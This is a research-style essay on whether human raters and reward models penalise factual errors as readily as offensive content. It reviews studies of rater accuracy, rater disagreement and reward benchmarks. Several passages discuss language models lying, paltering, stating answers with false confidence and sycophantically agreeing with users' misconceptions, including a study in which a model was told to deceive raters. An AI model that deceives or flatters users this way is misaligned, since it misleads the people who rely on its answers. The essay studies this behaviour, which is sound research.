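A rater's reaction is direct evidence only of whether that rater was offended. Frankfurt discusses an anecdote told by Fania Pascal, who knew Wittgenstein in Cambridge. While recovering from having her tonsils out, she told him that she felt like a dog that had been run over. By her account, he was disgusted and replied that she didn't know what such a dog feels like. Frankfurt found her remark so innocent that he wondered whether Wittgenstein had been joking. One listener's disgust or calm may be poor evidence of how others would react.

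Researchers usually define a toxic remark as one likely to make people leave a discussion. Raters can often predict this without being offended themselves. A rater need not be Welsh to recognise an insult to Welsh people. But unoffended raters have to rely on their knowledge of the language and the people concerned, rather than on their own feelings. Without that knowledge, they cannot judge the remark, just as they cannot tell whether a stated birthday is correct without knowing the real date.

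Offence follows patterns that facts lack, so developers could brief raters on common slurs more easily than on every date a model might get wrong. Briefing would help less with new coded terms.

Besides missing some offensive answers, raters may take offence at acceptable ones, such as a true and useful warning that a user's weight raises the risk of diabetes, or a history answer that quotes a slur in order to explain it. Training on these reactions would suppress accurate answers along with insults.

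### Whether models can lie, deceive or bullshit

So far the shop's reports have stood in for the chatbot's beliefs. Many people would object that a chatbot has no beliefs or intentions. If they are right, it cannot lie under the traditional definition of lying, or deceive under most definitions of deception.

Carson's definition complicates this conclusion. One version counts a false statement as a lie if the speaker warrants its truth without believing it. A chatbot without beliefs would always meet the second condition. Whether it was lying would then depend on whether a machine can warrant the truth of a statement, or only the company that offers it can.

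DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, accepts that models have no beliefs or intentions and blames their training. He argues that preference training makes models structurally indifferent to truth because raters reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, none of which encodes truth. That conclusion is too strong, because the reward favours the truth when raters notice errors often enough, as the worked example showed. Preference training rewards what looks true to raters, which should match the truth fairly well on subjects they know but may not on others.

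DeVilling more usefully points out that wording can hide a model's uncertainty. Suppose a model has 70% confidence in each of 50 trivia answers and gets 35 of them right. Its confidence matches its accuracy. But if it states every answer as fact, readers who trust it will be wrong 30% of the time without warning. A rater who sees only the wording cannot tell that the model was unsure.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued in a 2024 article that the text ChatGPT produces is bullshit. They distinguished soft bullshit, which is indifferent to truth, from hard bullshit, which also involves an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to. They held that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, because it either has no intentions, and so doesn't intend to tell the truth, or intends to produce convincing, human-like text, whether true or false. They thought it might also produce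 hard bullshit, since a system built to seem like an ordinary conversation partner might count as intending to mislead people about what it is. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a reply to their article, objects to applying Frankfurt's category of bullshit to language models.

The case for soft bullshit rests on a model's lack of any intention to be truthful, but a model without that intention could still give answers that depend on the facts, which is what matters to a user. A thermometer doesn't intend to tell the truth either, yet its readings depend on the temperature. The argument also applies better to a model trained only to imitate text than to one also trained on tasks with checkable answers, as the leading models now are.

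Other researchers replace beliefs and intentions with measurable functional substitutes. Liang and colleagues reject the view that AI has no beliefs in any meaningful sense. They define a model's "effective belief" as the probability it gives to a statement in a multiple-choice question, and its "effective intent" as the outcomes it prioritises. Their Bullshit Index scores how little a model's claims depend on its effective beliefs. By this approach, the tent chatbot's "Yes, it will" would look like a lie if the chatbot gave a low probability to the tent staying dry when asked neutrally. Ren and colleagues tested honesty in a similar way. The method assumes that the neutral question brings out what the model treats as true, but a model trained to please might give the pleasing answer there too.

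The Encyclopedia attributes to Smith a definition of lying that does not require beliefs. Any behaviour counts as lying if its function is to give others false information or deprive them of true information. By that definition, a harmless fly with a wasp's stripes is lying to birds. A model's falsehood could acquire such a function if training made it more common because raters believed it, as with the rarely noticed falsehood in the worked example. A falsehood that persists only because the model never learned the right answer would not have that function and would be closer to an honest error.

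It is debatable whether even the rewarded falsehood has the function of misinforming anyone. Training selected it because it won approval, and would have selected a true answer that raters liked equally well, so the falsehood is arguably closer to bullshit than to a lie.

The argument about raters doesn't depend on how this dispute is resolved. A rater who believes that the tent is waterproof is mistaken, whatever is going on inside the chatbot. The dispute matters only for determining which kind of falsehood the rater has missed.

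### What a rater would need to know

In principle, raters could recognise all of these faults if they had the right information.

| Fault | Information a rater would need |
|---|---|
| Open insult | The answer, and an ordinary knowledge of the language |
| Dogwhistle | The code, or how the phrase affects the people who hear it |
| Crude falsehood | The answer, and common knowledge |
| Honest error | The facts, to see the error; the chatbot's sources or beliefs, to see that it was honest |
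| Lie | The chatbot's sources, or some other evidence of what it treats as true |
| Palter | The facts that the answer leaves out, and what a reader is likely to conclude |
| Bullshit | What the chatbot had to go on when it answered |
| Successful deception | The facts, and what the reader believed afterwards |

Without such information, people find the subtler faults hard to judge consistently. Liang and colleagues asked participants in two studies, of 1,200 and 300 people, to judge model answers for forms of bullshit such as paltering and unverified claims. Agreement was barely above chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.03 and 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Low agreement doesn't show which judgments were wrong, but a reward model trained on such labels would receive a very noisy signal.

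To train a more truthful model, raters wouldn't have to separate lies from honest errors, because they could mark down both by knowing the facts. Palters (misleading true statements) and lucky guesses are harder to catch, because both can pass a fact-check. DeVilling describes a commercial model that was asked in October 2024 for the time in Tokyo and answered 3:47 PM. When challenged, it admitted that it had no access to the current time. A rater who checked a clock might have found the answer correct by luck, but knowing that the model had no clock would have been enough to mark it down.

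## Rater studies: catching factual errors and agreeing on offence

Paid raters rarely have the information needed to catch the subtler faults, and they have little time to look for it. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had people check the same texts for offence and factual errors, but found too little offensive material to compare the two.

### Ten kinds of error in 900 texts

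The 900 texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by four language models and by humans. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each text had any of ten faults, including harmful or offensive content, factual errors, repetition and refusal of a reasonable request. A different group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important.

Separate groups were necessary because looking for errors changes how people score. The people who marked errors also gave overall scores, and their scores followed the errors more closely than those of people who had never seen the list.

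Hosking and colleagues then fitted a regression that predicted the second group's scores from the first group's marks. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors also lowered it, but by much less. A reward model trained on such scores would learn to penalize refusals much more than factual errors.

Some of this gap may come from unreliable marking of factual errors. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the markers reached 0.94 on refusals but only 0.64 on factual errors. Unreliable marks would probably make the regression understate how much real errors affect the scores. The regression also can't show whether the scorers missed the errors or noticed them and didn't mind.

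Harmful content appeared in fewer than 1% of the texts. The rates for each source imply two or three texts out of 900, too few to estimate any effect on the scores. The difference between 0.64 and 0.94 therefore reflects error versus refusal and does not measure the effect of offence. To compare error and offence directly, researchers would have to plant insults as well as errors in otherwise similar answers and give them to the same raters.

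Hosking and colleagues also included answers that the same model had written for a different request. Raters scored these below the proper answer more than 97% of the time, so most were paying attention. But they also marked the misplaced answers as less factual, even though a description of the wrong product can be accurate. Their general impression of an answer affected their judgment of its facts.

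### Confident wording hides errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the style of 1,500 outputs with instructions that the raters couldn't see. They told the model either to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", to sound cautious and uncertain, to use simple language, or to use complex language. They generated some outputs without a style instruction.

The error markers were supposed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for each pair of outputs and typically more than £13 an hour, which implies less than three minutes to read two answers and check both for seven kinds of error. To estimate the true error rates, the three researchers carefully marked about 300 outputs themselves. Leaving out refusals, the shares marked as factually wrong were:

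| Wording | Marked by crowdworkers | Marked by the researchers | Share of errors caught, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The last column is the crowdworkers' rate divided by the researchers' rate. It is a maximum because it assumes every error the crowdworkers marked was real. It also assumes the researchers' smaller sample is typical of the rest.

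These are not detection rates for individual raters. In the first experiment, four people marked each text and the majority decided, with ties counting as half, so an error that only one person noticed was not counted. The second experiment had a similar set-up. If it used the same rule and raters noticed errors independently, an individual would have caught at most about 55% of the errors in cautious text, 30% in ordinary text and 18% in assertive text. The last figure is very close to the one-in-six threshold from the earlier worked example, below which training favours the falsehood.

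The rise in the researchers' column could be chance, because their percentages fit 6 errors in 48 cautious outputs, 12 in 59 ordinary ones and 14 in 57 assertive ones. The researchers also knew what they were testing for. The fall in the crowdworkers' column is better supported because it rests on several times as many outputs. Complex language made little difference to the crowdworkers, who marked factual errors in 5.1% of the simple outputs and 4.4% of the complex ones.

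Ratings of assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues note that assertiveness may raise quality ratings, or good answers may sound more assured. The cautious instruction produced the lowest quality scores, but it also raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and raters dislike refusals whatever their tone.

"Human Feedback is not Gold Standard" reports that Meta's Llama 2 13B, which was trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of quality. The paper calls this preliminary evidence that such training increases assertiveness more than quality. The comparison is weak because the two models differ in size, data and developer.

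### Choosing the wrong answer

Marking errors is a different task from choosing between answers. Two studies measured the choices themselves.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions and asks for a comment. Crowdworkers saw one answer that agreed with the user and one that explained the mistake. Five people judged each pair, without checking facts elsewhere. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions.

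The test was biased towards falsehood because the researchers had told a model to deceive people and then picked the most promising of 4,096 attempts for each misconception. Ordinary models' errors would often be less persuasive. But the raters had an advantage over ordinary users, because they had not stated the false belief themselves.

The results for the hardest misconceptions need some caution. The researchers measured difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each statement being true, and they acknowledge that some of the supposed misconceptions may be correct. The hardest group includes the claim that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease, which a careful rater might defend. Some apparent failures in this group may reflect doubt about whether the statements are false.

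In the paper, the reward model used for Claude 2 scored the agreeable falsehood above a bare denial, such as "That seems wrong to me", 95% of the time. When the alternative was a full correction of one of the hardest misconceptions, it still scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time.

Sharma and colleagues also examined 15,000 of the helpfulness comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected for training. GPT-4 labelled the answers in each pair for 23 features, and a statistical model used the labels to predict the raters' choices, with 71.3% accuracy on pairs not used to fit it. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. However, GPT-4 judged truthfulness, so if a falsehood fooled the raters and GPT-4 labelled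 it truthful, the analysis would have counted it as a truth that raters liked.

In *Fool Me, Fool Me* (2024), Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria told 71 people that ChatGPT didn't know about a certain recent event, and that one of its two answers admitted this while the other gave false information. Participants didn't need to detect the error themselves, yet they chose the false answer in 247 of 355 comparisons (69.6%). Contrary to the worked example's assumption, people who knew about the fault mostly picked the faulty answer. A reward model that fitted their choices would score the falsehood about 0.83 above the admission of ignorance.

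In a variant, 80 other people also had to say whether a sentence from their chosen answer was true, and they had to wait 30 seconds if they were wrong. They still chose the falsehood 68% of the time. Of those who chose it, 85% then judged the sentence correctly, so most had understood what they were choosing.

It is less clear what their choice meant. The instructions asked only which response they preferred, and nobody had to rely on the answer. In their comments, participants said they trusted ChatGPT more when it admitted ignorance. In the variant, people with a bachelor's degree chose the falsehood 76% of the time and everyone else about 15%. Education made no significant difference in the first version, so the result may depend heavily on who took part.

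The same team ran two further experiments in which both answers contained identical statements, but one answer had the false statements struck out in grey and the true ones in bold. In the simpler experiment, participants chose the unmarked answer 60% of the time. This fell to 51% when they had to judge a sentence afterwards. Participants described the unmarked answer as neater, so layout may explain most of the preference. These results suggest that Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues found a real dislike of "I don't know", but not a general preference for falsehood.

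### Careless raters and fallible experts

Raters also miss errors when they have the evidence in front of them. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, gave 124 crowdworkers hotel descriptions with short promotional summaries and asked them to mark anything the description didn't support. One of the two attention checks described a hotel in Dubai with views across the Hudson River to New Jersey. Only 24% of the workers passed the checks, although the researchers had recruited native English speakers with good records and offered a bonus for passing.

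That figure isn't a general detection rate. In an earlier dataset on the same task, 30 people judged each example, and 19 to 22 of them had passed a single check with a very prominent error. The later task was harder because workers had to find and highlight the exact words.

Many workers also marked errors that weren't there. Experts at the travel company Trivago reviewed 60 of the marked passages and found no error in 32. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that when workers couldn't quickly find a fact in a long description, they marked it as false. False alarms weaken preference training too, because a rater who imagines errors in a true answer may choose a false one instead.

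Hosking and colleagues' results suggest that careful checking finds many errors that crowdworkers miss. Specialists should do better than crowdworkers, but expertise is not enough when the material is difficult. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level researchers to check claims in long AI-written reports on subjects in which they had published. The team hid test claims with known answers among the others, with four planted errors for every sound claim. The specialists knew about the hidden tests and knew they had to pass them to receive full pay.

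The specialists got 60.8% of the test items right. If any verdict other than "supported" counted as catching an error, rejecting every claim would have scored 80%, and the specialists caught between 51% and 76% of the planted errors, depending on how many sound claims they wrongly rejected. Their accuracy later rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which they reviewed evidence from AI agents, so much of the difficulty lay in finding the evidence.

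Experts can recognise false but plausible statements that they worry would mislead non-experts. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), five of the ten specialists who reviewed answers to scholarly questions raised this concern. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that its evaluators relied heavily on an answer's length, formality and number of citations, none of which guarantees that the answer is true.

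Crowdworkers are unreliable at more than checking facts. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), crowdworkers doing general text-labelling tasks agreed with other human coders less than language models did. Hurried work could also make labels for offence less reliable, so poor results on factual errors don't by themselves show that raters are better at noticing insults.

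### Who finds what offensive

The best-known studies of offence compare different raters as well as different texts. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 social-media posts from 1 to 5 for offensiveness and racism. Five posts were racially prejudiced against Black people, five were harmless posts in African American English, and five contained swearing but no slurs. Participants then answered questions about their identity and beliefs.

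Participants' beliefs mattered most to how offensive they found the posts. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate the anti-Black posts as less offensive (a correlation of −0.51), as did those with more conservative politics (−0.37). Those who believed more strongly that hate speech does harm tended to rate them as more offensive (+0.45). Race made a smaller difference, with Black participants giving these posts an average of 3.85 and white participants 3.59, so both groups found them offensive overall.

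Sap and colleagues also ran a study closer to ordinary data collection, with 571 posts, 173 participants and six ratings per post. People with more racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less toxic. More conservative participants tended to rate African American English as more toxic.

A lower offensiveness rating does not necessarily change which of two answers a rater prefers. A rater who gives an insult 3 out of 5 and one who gives it 5 will both choose a clean answer that they rate 1. Disagreement becomes a problem when raters rank two answers in opposite orders. For example, given a polite but racist answer and a harmless answer in African American English, one rater might object to the first and another to the second. Sap and colleagues did not test such pairs, but their results suggest that raters would disagree in this way.

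Some of the posts were also fairly subtle, such as one asking why there is no white history month, and were closer to the dogwhistles discussed earlier than to open abuse. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether raters would agree that a chatbot was offensive if it called its user an idiot. They would probably disagree less about that.

Their results also affect how researchers measure offensiveness in models. They compared people's ratings of the posts with scores from Perspective, the automatic toxicity scorer. Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts matched the ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs better than the ratings of people who scored low. A model could therefore get better Perspective scores while still producing text that many readers find racist.

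Conversations with chatbots show similar differences. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States each judge the same 350 conversations, in which human testers had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. They removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation instead of the usual three to five.

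Groups differed in how much their members agreed, but their ranking depended on the measure. Latine raters agreed most by a standard measure of reliability, while white raters agreed most by the share who chose the most popular answer.

The dataset is unusually relevant because the same people judged unfair bias and misinformation in the same conversations, so researchers could use it to compare agreement on the two faults without changing the raters or the material. Agreement alone wouldn't show which raters were right about misinformation. Aroyo and colleagues also collected labels from a trust-and-safety expert, but these cover safety in general rather than the truth of each statement.

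In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) studied harmful requests rather than offensive text. They had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 user prompts from 0 to 100. The prompts' features explained about 27% of the variation in ratings, while raters' traits explained about 2%, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits.

People who had experienced more toxicity online gave higher ratings, while men, more educated people and liberals gave lower ones. Sap and colleagues found the opposite political difference for anti-Black posts, so a developer can't correct for politics by assuming that one side is more sensitive to everything.

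### Raters who contradict themselves

Raters also disagree with their own earlier scores. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched PRISM, a collection of people's scores for chatbot answers, and found 683 pairs in which the same person had scored nearly the same thing twice. The two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in about 20% of these pairs. One person had scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 at different times. Such noise may be harmless, since there is little in a greeting to like or dislike.

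Other contradictions matter more, such as when one person in the PluriHarms data gave the maximum harm rating of 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's safety controls, but gave 0 to an equivalent request in different words. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons between prompts with equivalent meanings, the ratings differed by more than 30 points. But these comparisons came from only three pairs of prompts, so the rate could be quite different with others.

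Ghafouri and colleagues then split the PluriHarms raters at the median inconsistency score. The more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. If inconsistency were only random noise, the two halves should have had similar averages. The difference may partly reflect the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

The researchers' most striking claim is that removing highly inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The paper's appendix suggests a smaller number. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11.

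The headline figure seems to combine the effect of removing inconsistent raters (17 of 150 prompts, or 11.3%) with the effect of removing consistent ones (11 prompts, or 7.3%). Together they make 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which almost exactly matches the headline. The claim describes only the first effect, which would be 11.3%.

Even that may be high for ordinary data, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts, on which a small shift in ratings can change the majority verdict. The test also removed half of the raters, not just a few especially erratic ones, and it concerned harmful requests, not insults in a model's answers. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters would produce a better reward model.

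### Disagreement and shared error

Raters can disagree with one another, or they can agree and be wrong. Collecting more ratings helps with the first problem but not the second. Suppose each person's rating equals the correct value, plus a bias $b$ that everyone shares, plus independent personal variation with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $n$ raters, the expected squared error of their average is

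$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

If $\sigma$ is 30 points and there is no shared bias, the typical error of the average falls from 30 points with one rater to 3 with a hundred. If the raters also share a bias of 20 points, the typical error stays above 20 however many raters there are.

Majority voting can make errors more common when most raters share a false belief, and the effect grows with the number of raters. If 70% of raters believe a medical myth and vote accordingly, a randomly chosen rater picks the true answer 30% of the time, but a majority of eleven picks it only about 8% of the time.

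Huang and colleagues point out that high agreement between raters can hide factual errors they have missed. If nine raters in ten accept the same wrong birthday, two raters picked at random will agree 82% of the time. If seven in ten recognise the error, two raters will agree only 58% of the time, even though the group is far more accurate.

Testing raters for consistency, as Ghafouri and colleagues propose, doesn't solve this either, because someone who firmly believes a myth will give the same wrong answer every time and pass. Developers can use disagreement between raters to find items that need another look, but this won't reveal errors that the raters share.

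Raters may not share a single, stable preference about offence that averaging could recover. When groups have different standards, adding raters from the same pool makes that pool's average more precise but doesn't remove the disagreement between groups. The average may not match any particular reader's view.

The make-up of the rater pool then matters more than its size, though not always by much. Based on Sap and colleagues' averages for the anti-Black posts, a pool that was 13% Black and otherwise white would give a rating of about 3.62, while an evenly divided pool would give 3.72. Changing the mix of raters' beliefs could have a larger effect, since ratings varied more with beliefs than with race.

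Raters can also make the same mistakes about offence, such as failing to recognise 88 as a neo-Nazi code. Developers can reduce this risk through how they choose raters. Ouyang and colleagues selected theirs partly for their ability to recognise sensitive speech.

These studies give rough estimates of how many factual errors raters catch, which are low for confident text, but no comparable rate for insults in model answers. Both Black and white participants gave anti-Black posts high ratings, which suggests that most people notice fairly open racism. This supports the view that raters catch offence more easily than factual errors, but doesn't show how large the difference is.

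| Study | Fault | Design | Result | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosking and colleagues, first experiment | Ten faults, including factual error | One group marked 900 texts and another scored them | Factual errors lowered scores much less than refusals; agreement was 0.64 and 0.94 | Under 1% of texts were harmful |
| Hosking and colleagues, second experiment | Factual error | 1,500 outputs in different styles; researchers checked about 300 | Crowdworkers marked 2.2% of assertive outputs as wrong, researchers 24.6% | Few confirmed errors; the checkers knew the hypothesis |
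| Sharma and colleagues | Agreement with a misconception | Five people judged each of 266 pairs without checking facts | Raters usually chose the correction, but less often for harder items | Unusually persuasive falsehoods; some doubtful answer keys |
| Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues | Known falsehood | 71 people chose between a false answer and an admission of ignorance | 69.6% of choices favoured the falsehood | Tests preference, not detection; nobody relied on the answers |
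| Schmidtová and colleagues | Claims a source doesn't support | 124 crowdworkers marked hotel summaries | 24% passed the attention checks; over half of 60 reviewed marks were false alarms | Pass rates varied greatly with the task |
| Huang and colleagues | Errors in research reports | PhD-level specialists judged hidden test claims | 60.8% correct without help | Long, difficult reports, unlike most chatbot answers |
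| Sap and colleagues | Offensive posts | 641 people rated 15 posts; 173 people rated 571 | Ratings of anti-Black posts fell as racist beliefs rose (−0.51) | Social-media posts; no choices between pairs |
| Aroyo and colleagues | Unsafe chatbot answers | 104 people judged the same 350 conversations | Agreement differed between groups and between measures | Testers had provoked the chatbot; agreement is not accuracy |
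| Li and colleagues | Harmful requests | 100 people rated 150 prompts | Prompt features explained far more variation than raters' traits | Many borderline cases; no model answers |
| Ghafouri and colleagues | Harmful requests | Compared consistent and inconsistent raters of the same 150 prompts | Reported 18.6% of verdicts reversed; the details suggest 11.3% | Borderline prompts; no test of the effect on training |

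## Reward models and trained models measured on both faults

The rater studies reported how often people catch factual errors, but not how often they catch insults in a model's answers. The two faults are easier to compare in reward models, because researchers can have these models score thousands of answers that differ in one respect.

### Planted faults in long answers

Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, planted faults in long answers and checked whether reward models marked them down. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 answer 100 prompts at eight lengths each, from about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They inserted a false statement into one copy of an answer and a similar but true statement at the same place in another copy. A second set of pairs used a harmful phrase and a harmless counterpart. The reward model had to score the clean copy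 higher, so guessing would succeed half the time.

This is close to the worked example, in which two answers differ in a single fault. Both copies contain an insertion, so awkwardly inserted text should lower their scores equally.

The test has 7,200 pairs. That total fits a design with one fault per pair, in which a 1,000-token answer has one possible place for the fault and an 8,000-token answer has eight. This design would give 100 pairs for each fault at each length and place, so a ten-point difference between the faults at a single length and place could easily be chance.

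The test compared an ordinary reward model from Skywork with GPT-4o, a general language model used as a judge. GPT-4o generally caught fewer faults as the answers grew longer, and it did worse on faults in the middle of an answer than at either end. Length affected the Skywork model less, but it did best on faults near the end. The researchers suggest this is because its training pairs share a prompt and differ only after it. A false date early in a long answer may therefore lower the reward less than the same date in the last paragraph.

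Huang and colleagues plot accuracy for the two faults separately, but their analysis is about position and length, and they don't say which fault the models caught more often.

Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because the harmful phrases were probably easier to spot than the false statements. GPT-4o wrote each false statement to fit the surrounding text, while the harmful phrases came from a predefined set based on common safety problems. A stock phrase about weapons would stand out in an essay on gardening, regardless of what a reward model had learned about harm. A fairer test would also fit the harmful phrases to the text, for example by adding a prejudiced remark to a paragraph about the people it targets.

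### Higher scores for safety than for facts

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a broader benchmark, reports separate scores for factuality and safety. It gave reward models one good answer and three bad ones to the same prompt, and counted how often the good one scored highest. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Of the 1,865 prompts, 475 tested factuality and 450 tested safety.

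The 21 leading models on the list average about 77% on factuality and 92% on safety. Each scored 4 to 24 points higher on safety. At face value, these scores support the claim that reward models treat the two faults differently.

Safety here means refusing or complying when one should, not being inoffensive. In one example, a user asks for a detailed guide to building a homemade tattoo gun. The good answer declines and the three bad ones give instructions, but none of the four insults anybody. Every safety prompt has this split of one refusal and three compliant answers, so a reward model could score very well just by favouring refusals.

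The factual questions don't allow this shortcut. One asks for the differences between Test and one-day cricket, and a bad answer includes a made-up "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes. A reward model must have learned something about cricket to mark that answer down.

The factuality scores may also be too high. GPT-4o first sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer from each set of four, and the researchers discarded the roughly 30% of cases in which the two models disagreed. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it probably also removes many of the errors that one of the models missed, which are the most plausible falsehoods.

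The researchers produced many of the remaining errors by telling models to make subtle factual mistakes. Reward models scored lower when the test used only mistakes that models had made without being told to, and Malik and colleagues conclude that reward models are good at detecting induced errors. They kept both kinds because natural mistakes alone left too few questions. The 77% average therefore probably overstates how well these reward models would catch the errors that arise in ordinary training. The false statements in the long-answer test may have been too easy to detect for the same reason.

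### What changes the gap

The same team trained 120 reward models of its own, varying the starting model and the comparisons. The table gives the best result for several combinations. "8B" and "70B" mean 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, a measure of model size.

| Starting model | Comparisons used | Factuality | Safety | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu | 74.3% | 81.1% | 6.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Skywork | 62.9% | 88.0% | 25.1 |
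| Tulu 3 8B | Both | 73.3% | 89.8% | 16.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Tulu | 75.4% | 86.7% | 11.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Skywork | 62.5% | 92.0% | 29.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Both | 74.3% | 89.6% | 15.3 |
| Tulu 3 70B | Both | 80.8% | 86.9% | 6.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Both | 81.3% | 88.4% | 7.1 |

The size of the gap depends on the comparisons used to train the reward model. Reward models trained from the same 8B model had a gap of 7 points with one set of comparisons and 25 points with another. A model trained on the Skywork set, about 80,000 comparisons selected from existing collections, learns more about refusing and less about facts.

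Increasing the reward model's size from 8B to 70B parameters, with the same comparisons, raised its factuality score by about seven points and slightly lowered its safety score. We would expect this if smaller reward models often lack the knowledge they need.

GPT-4o, not human raters, judged all 270,000 Tulu comparisons. A reward model trained only on these comparisons still did better on safety than on facts, so human raters missing errors cannot be the only cause of such gaps. GPT-4o may have missed errors too.

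A gap in a reward model may not be the same size in the language model trained with it. When the researchers used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers, the benchmark score correlated strongly with the results (0.87), and the factuality score was the best predictor of all. The benchmark score was a much poorer predictor of results in reinforcement learning. Nine reward models with benchmark scores from 50 to 69 produced language models that were almost equally good, averaging between 59.5 and 60.7 across nine tasks.

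The model a reward model was built on mattered more than its benchmark score. One built on Llama scored 72.9 on the benchmark but barely improved a Tulu language model, from 54.1 to 54.5. One built on Tulu itself scored only 49.8 but raised the same language model to 60.2. Malik and colleagues advise developers to use a reward model from the same family as the language model.

Following that advice could make a model less truthful. A reward model from the same family was trained on much the same text, so it may make the same factual errors as the language model and fail to penalise them. The researchers found that reward models rank answers from their own family slightly higher than other reward models do, but didn't test whether this preference extends to shared errors.

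### Passing on a false or prejudiced claim

A third test measures how a reward model responds when an accurate summary has to repeat something false or prejudiced. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) built 940 pairs of short documents for *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, each presenting a claim as the conclusion of a large study. One document in each pair makes a claim that models accept, and the other makes a conflicting claim, such as that the MMR vaccine causes autism.

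The researchers used fixed templates to write two responses for each case, one reporting the document accurately and one misreporting it. They matched the responses for length and style, then scored them with the reward model released with Tulu 3.

| Kind of claim | Pairs | Accurate report scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Political, historical and scientific questions without a settled answer | 612 | 97.4% |
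| Direct social bias | 360 | 93.9% |
| Other social bias | 204 | 71.6% |
| Scientific misinformation | 104 | 68.3% |
| Health and safety misinformation | 104 | 50.0% |
| False statements of fact | 104 | 23.1% |

The last figure measures faithfulness to a source, not truthfulness. In about three pairs out of four, the reward model scored an inaccurate report higher than one that accurately passed on a false claim. A likely reason is that it had learned to give false statements low scores, even when the task was to report what somebody else had written. The low percentage may therefore reflect a preference for true statements.

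Accurate reports of prejudiced claims did far better than accurate reports of false facts. On this reading, the results go against the common view, because the reports of prejudiced claims should have done worst if the reward model penalised offence more heavily than falsehood.

The comparison is limited because reporting a prejudice is milder than voicing it. The false claims were also ones that models tend to detect, whereas the common view is about falsehoods that go undetected.

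When Zahraei and colleagues repeated the test with real summaries instead of templates, the reward model now scored accurate summaries of the social bias and misinformation documents slightly lower than inaccurate ones, though the difference could have been chance. They explain that the inaccurate summaries in this version were fluent, well-organised corrections, which the reward model scored highly for their quality.

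### InstructGPT before and after training

The best-known measurements of a language model before and after preference training come from 2022 and concern GPT-3, so they are dated. They also fit the common view badly. Ouyang and colleagues tested tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text. They found made-up information in 41% of GPT-3's answers and 21% of InstructGPT's.

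In the toxicity test, both models continued the openings of sentences, many of them already toxic. When the prompt asked for polite and respectful text, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic continuations than GPT-3. Without that request, the two models were about equally toxic. When the prompt asked for biased and offensive language, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3.

Made-up content fell by about half, while toxic output fell by a quarter at best. This contradicts a simple version of the view that preference training suppresses offensiveness more easily than falsehood, though the two tests differed greatly in difficulty. A rater can check a summary against the text on the screen, so made-up content was easier to catch there than a wrong birthday would be. The toxicity test was unusually severe because the researchers chose as many highly toxic openings as mild ones. On prompts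 from real users, outputs that denigrated a protected class were too rare to show a difference between the models.

InstructGPT made some progress on facts that weren't in the prompt. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, though the smallest, 1.3-billion-parameter version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Raters may recognise many of these misconceptions, so this improvement, too, is mainly evidence about falsehoods that people can catch.

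All these figures compare the final model with the original GPT-3, so they include the effect of supervised fine-tuning, which may account for most of the reduction in toxicity. Human raters judged the model trained with supervised fine-tuning alone to be the least toxic of all. Its continuations also fitted the openings worst, and the researchers suspect that many were very short or broken. Still, there is no sign that learning from raters' comparisons reduced toxicity any further.

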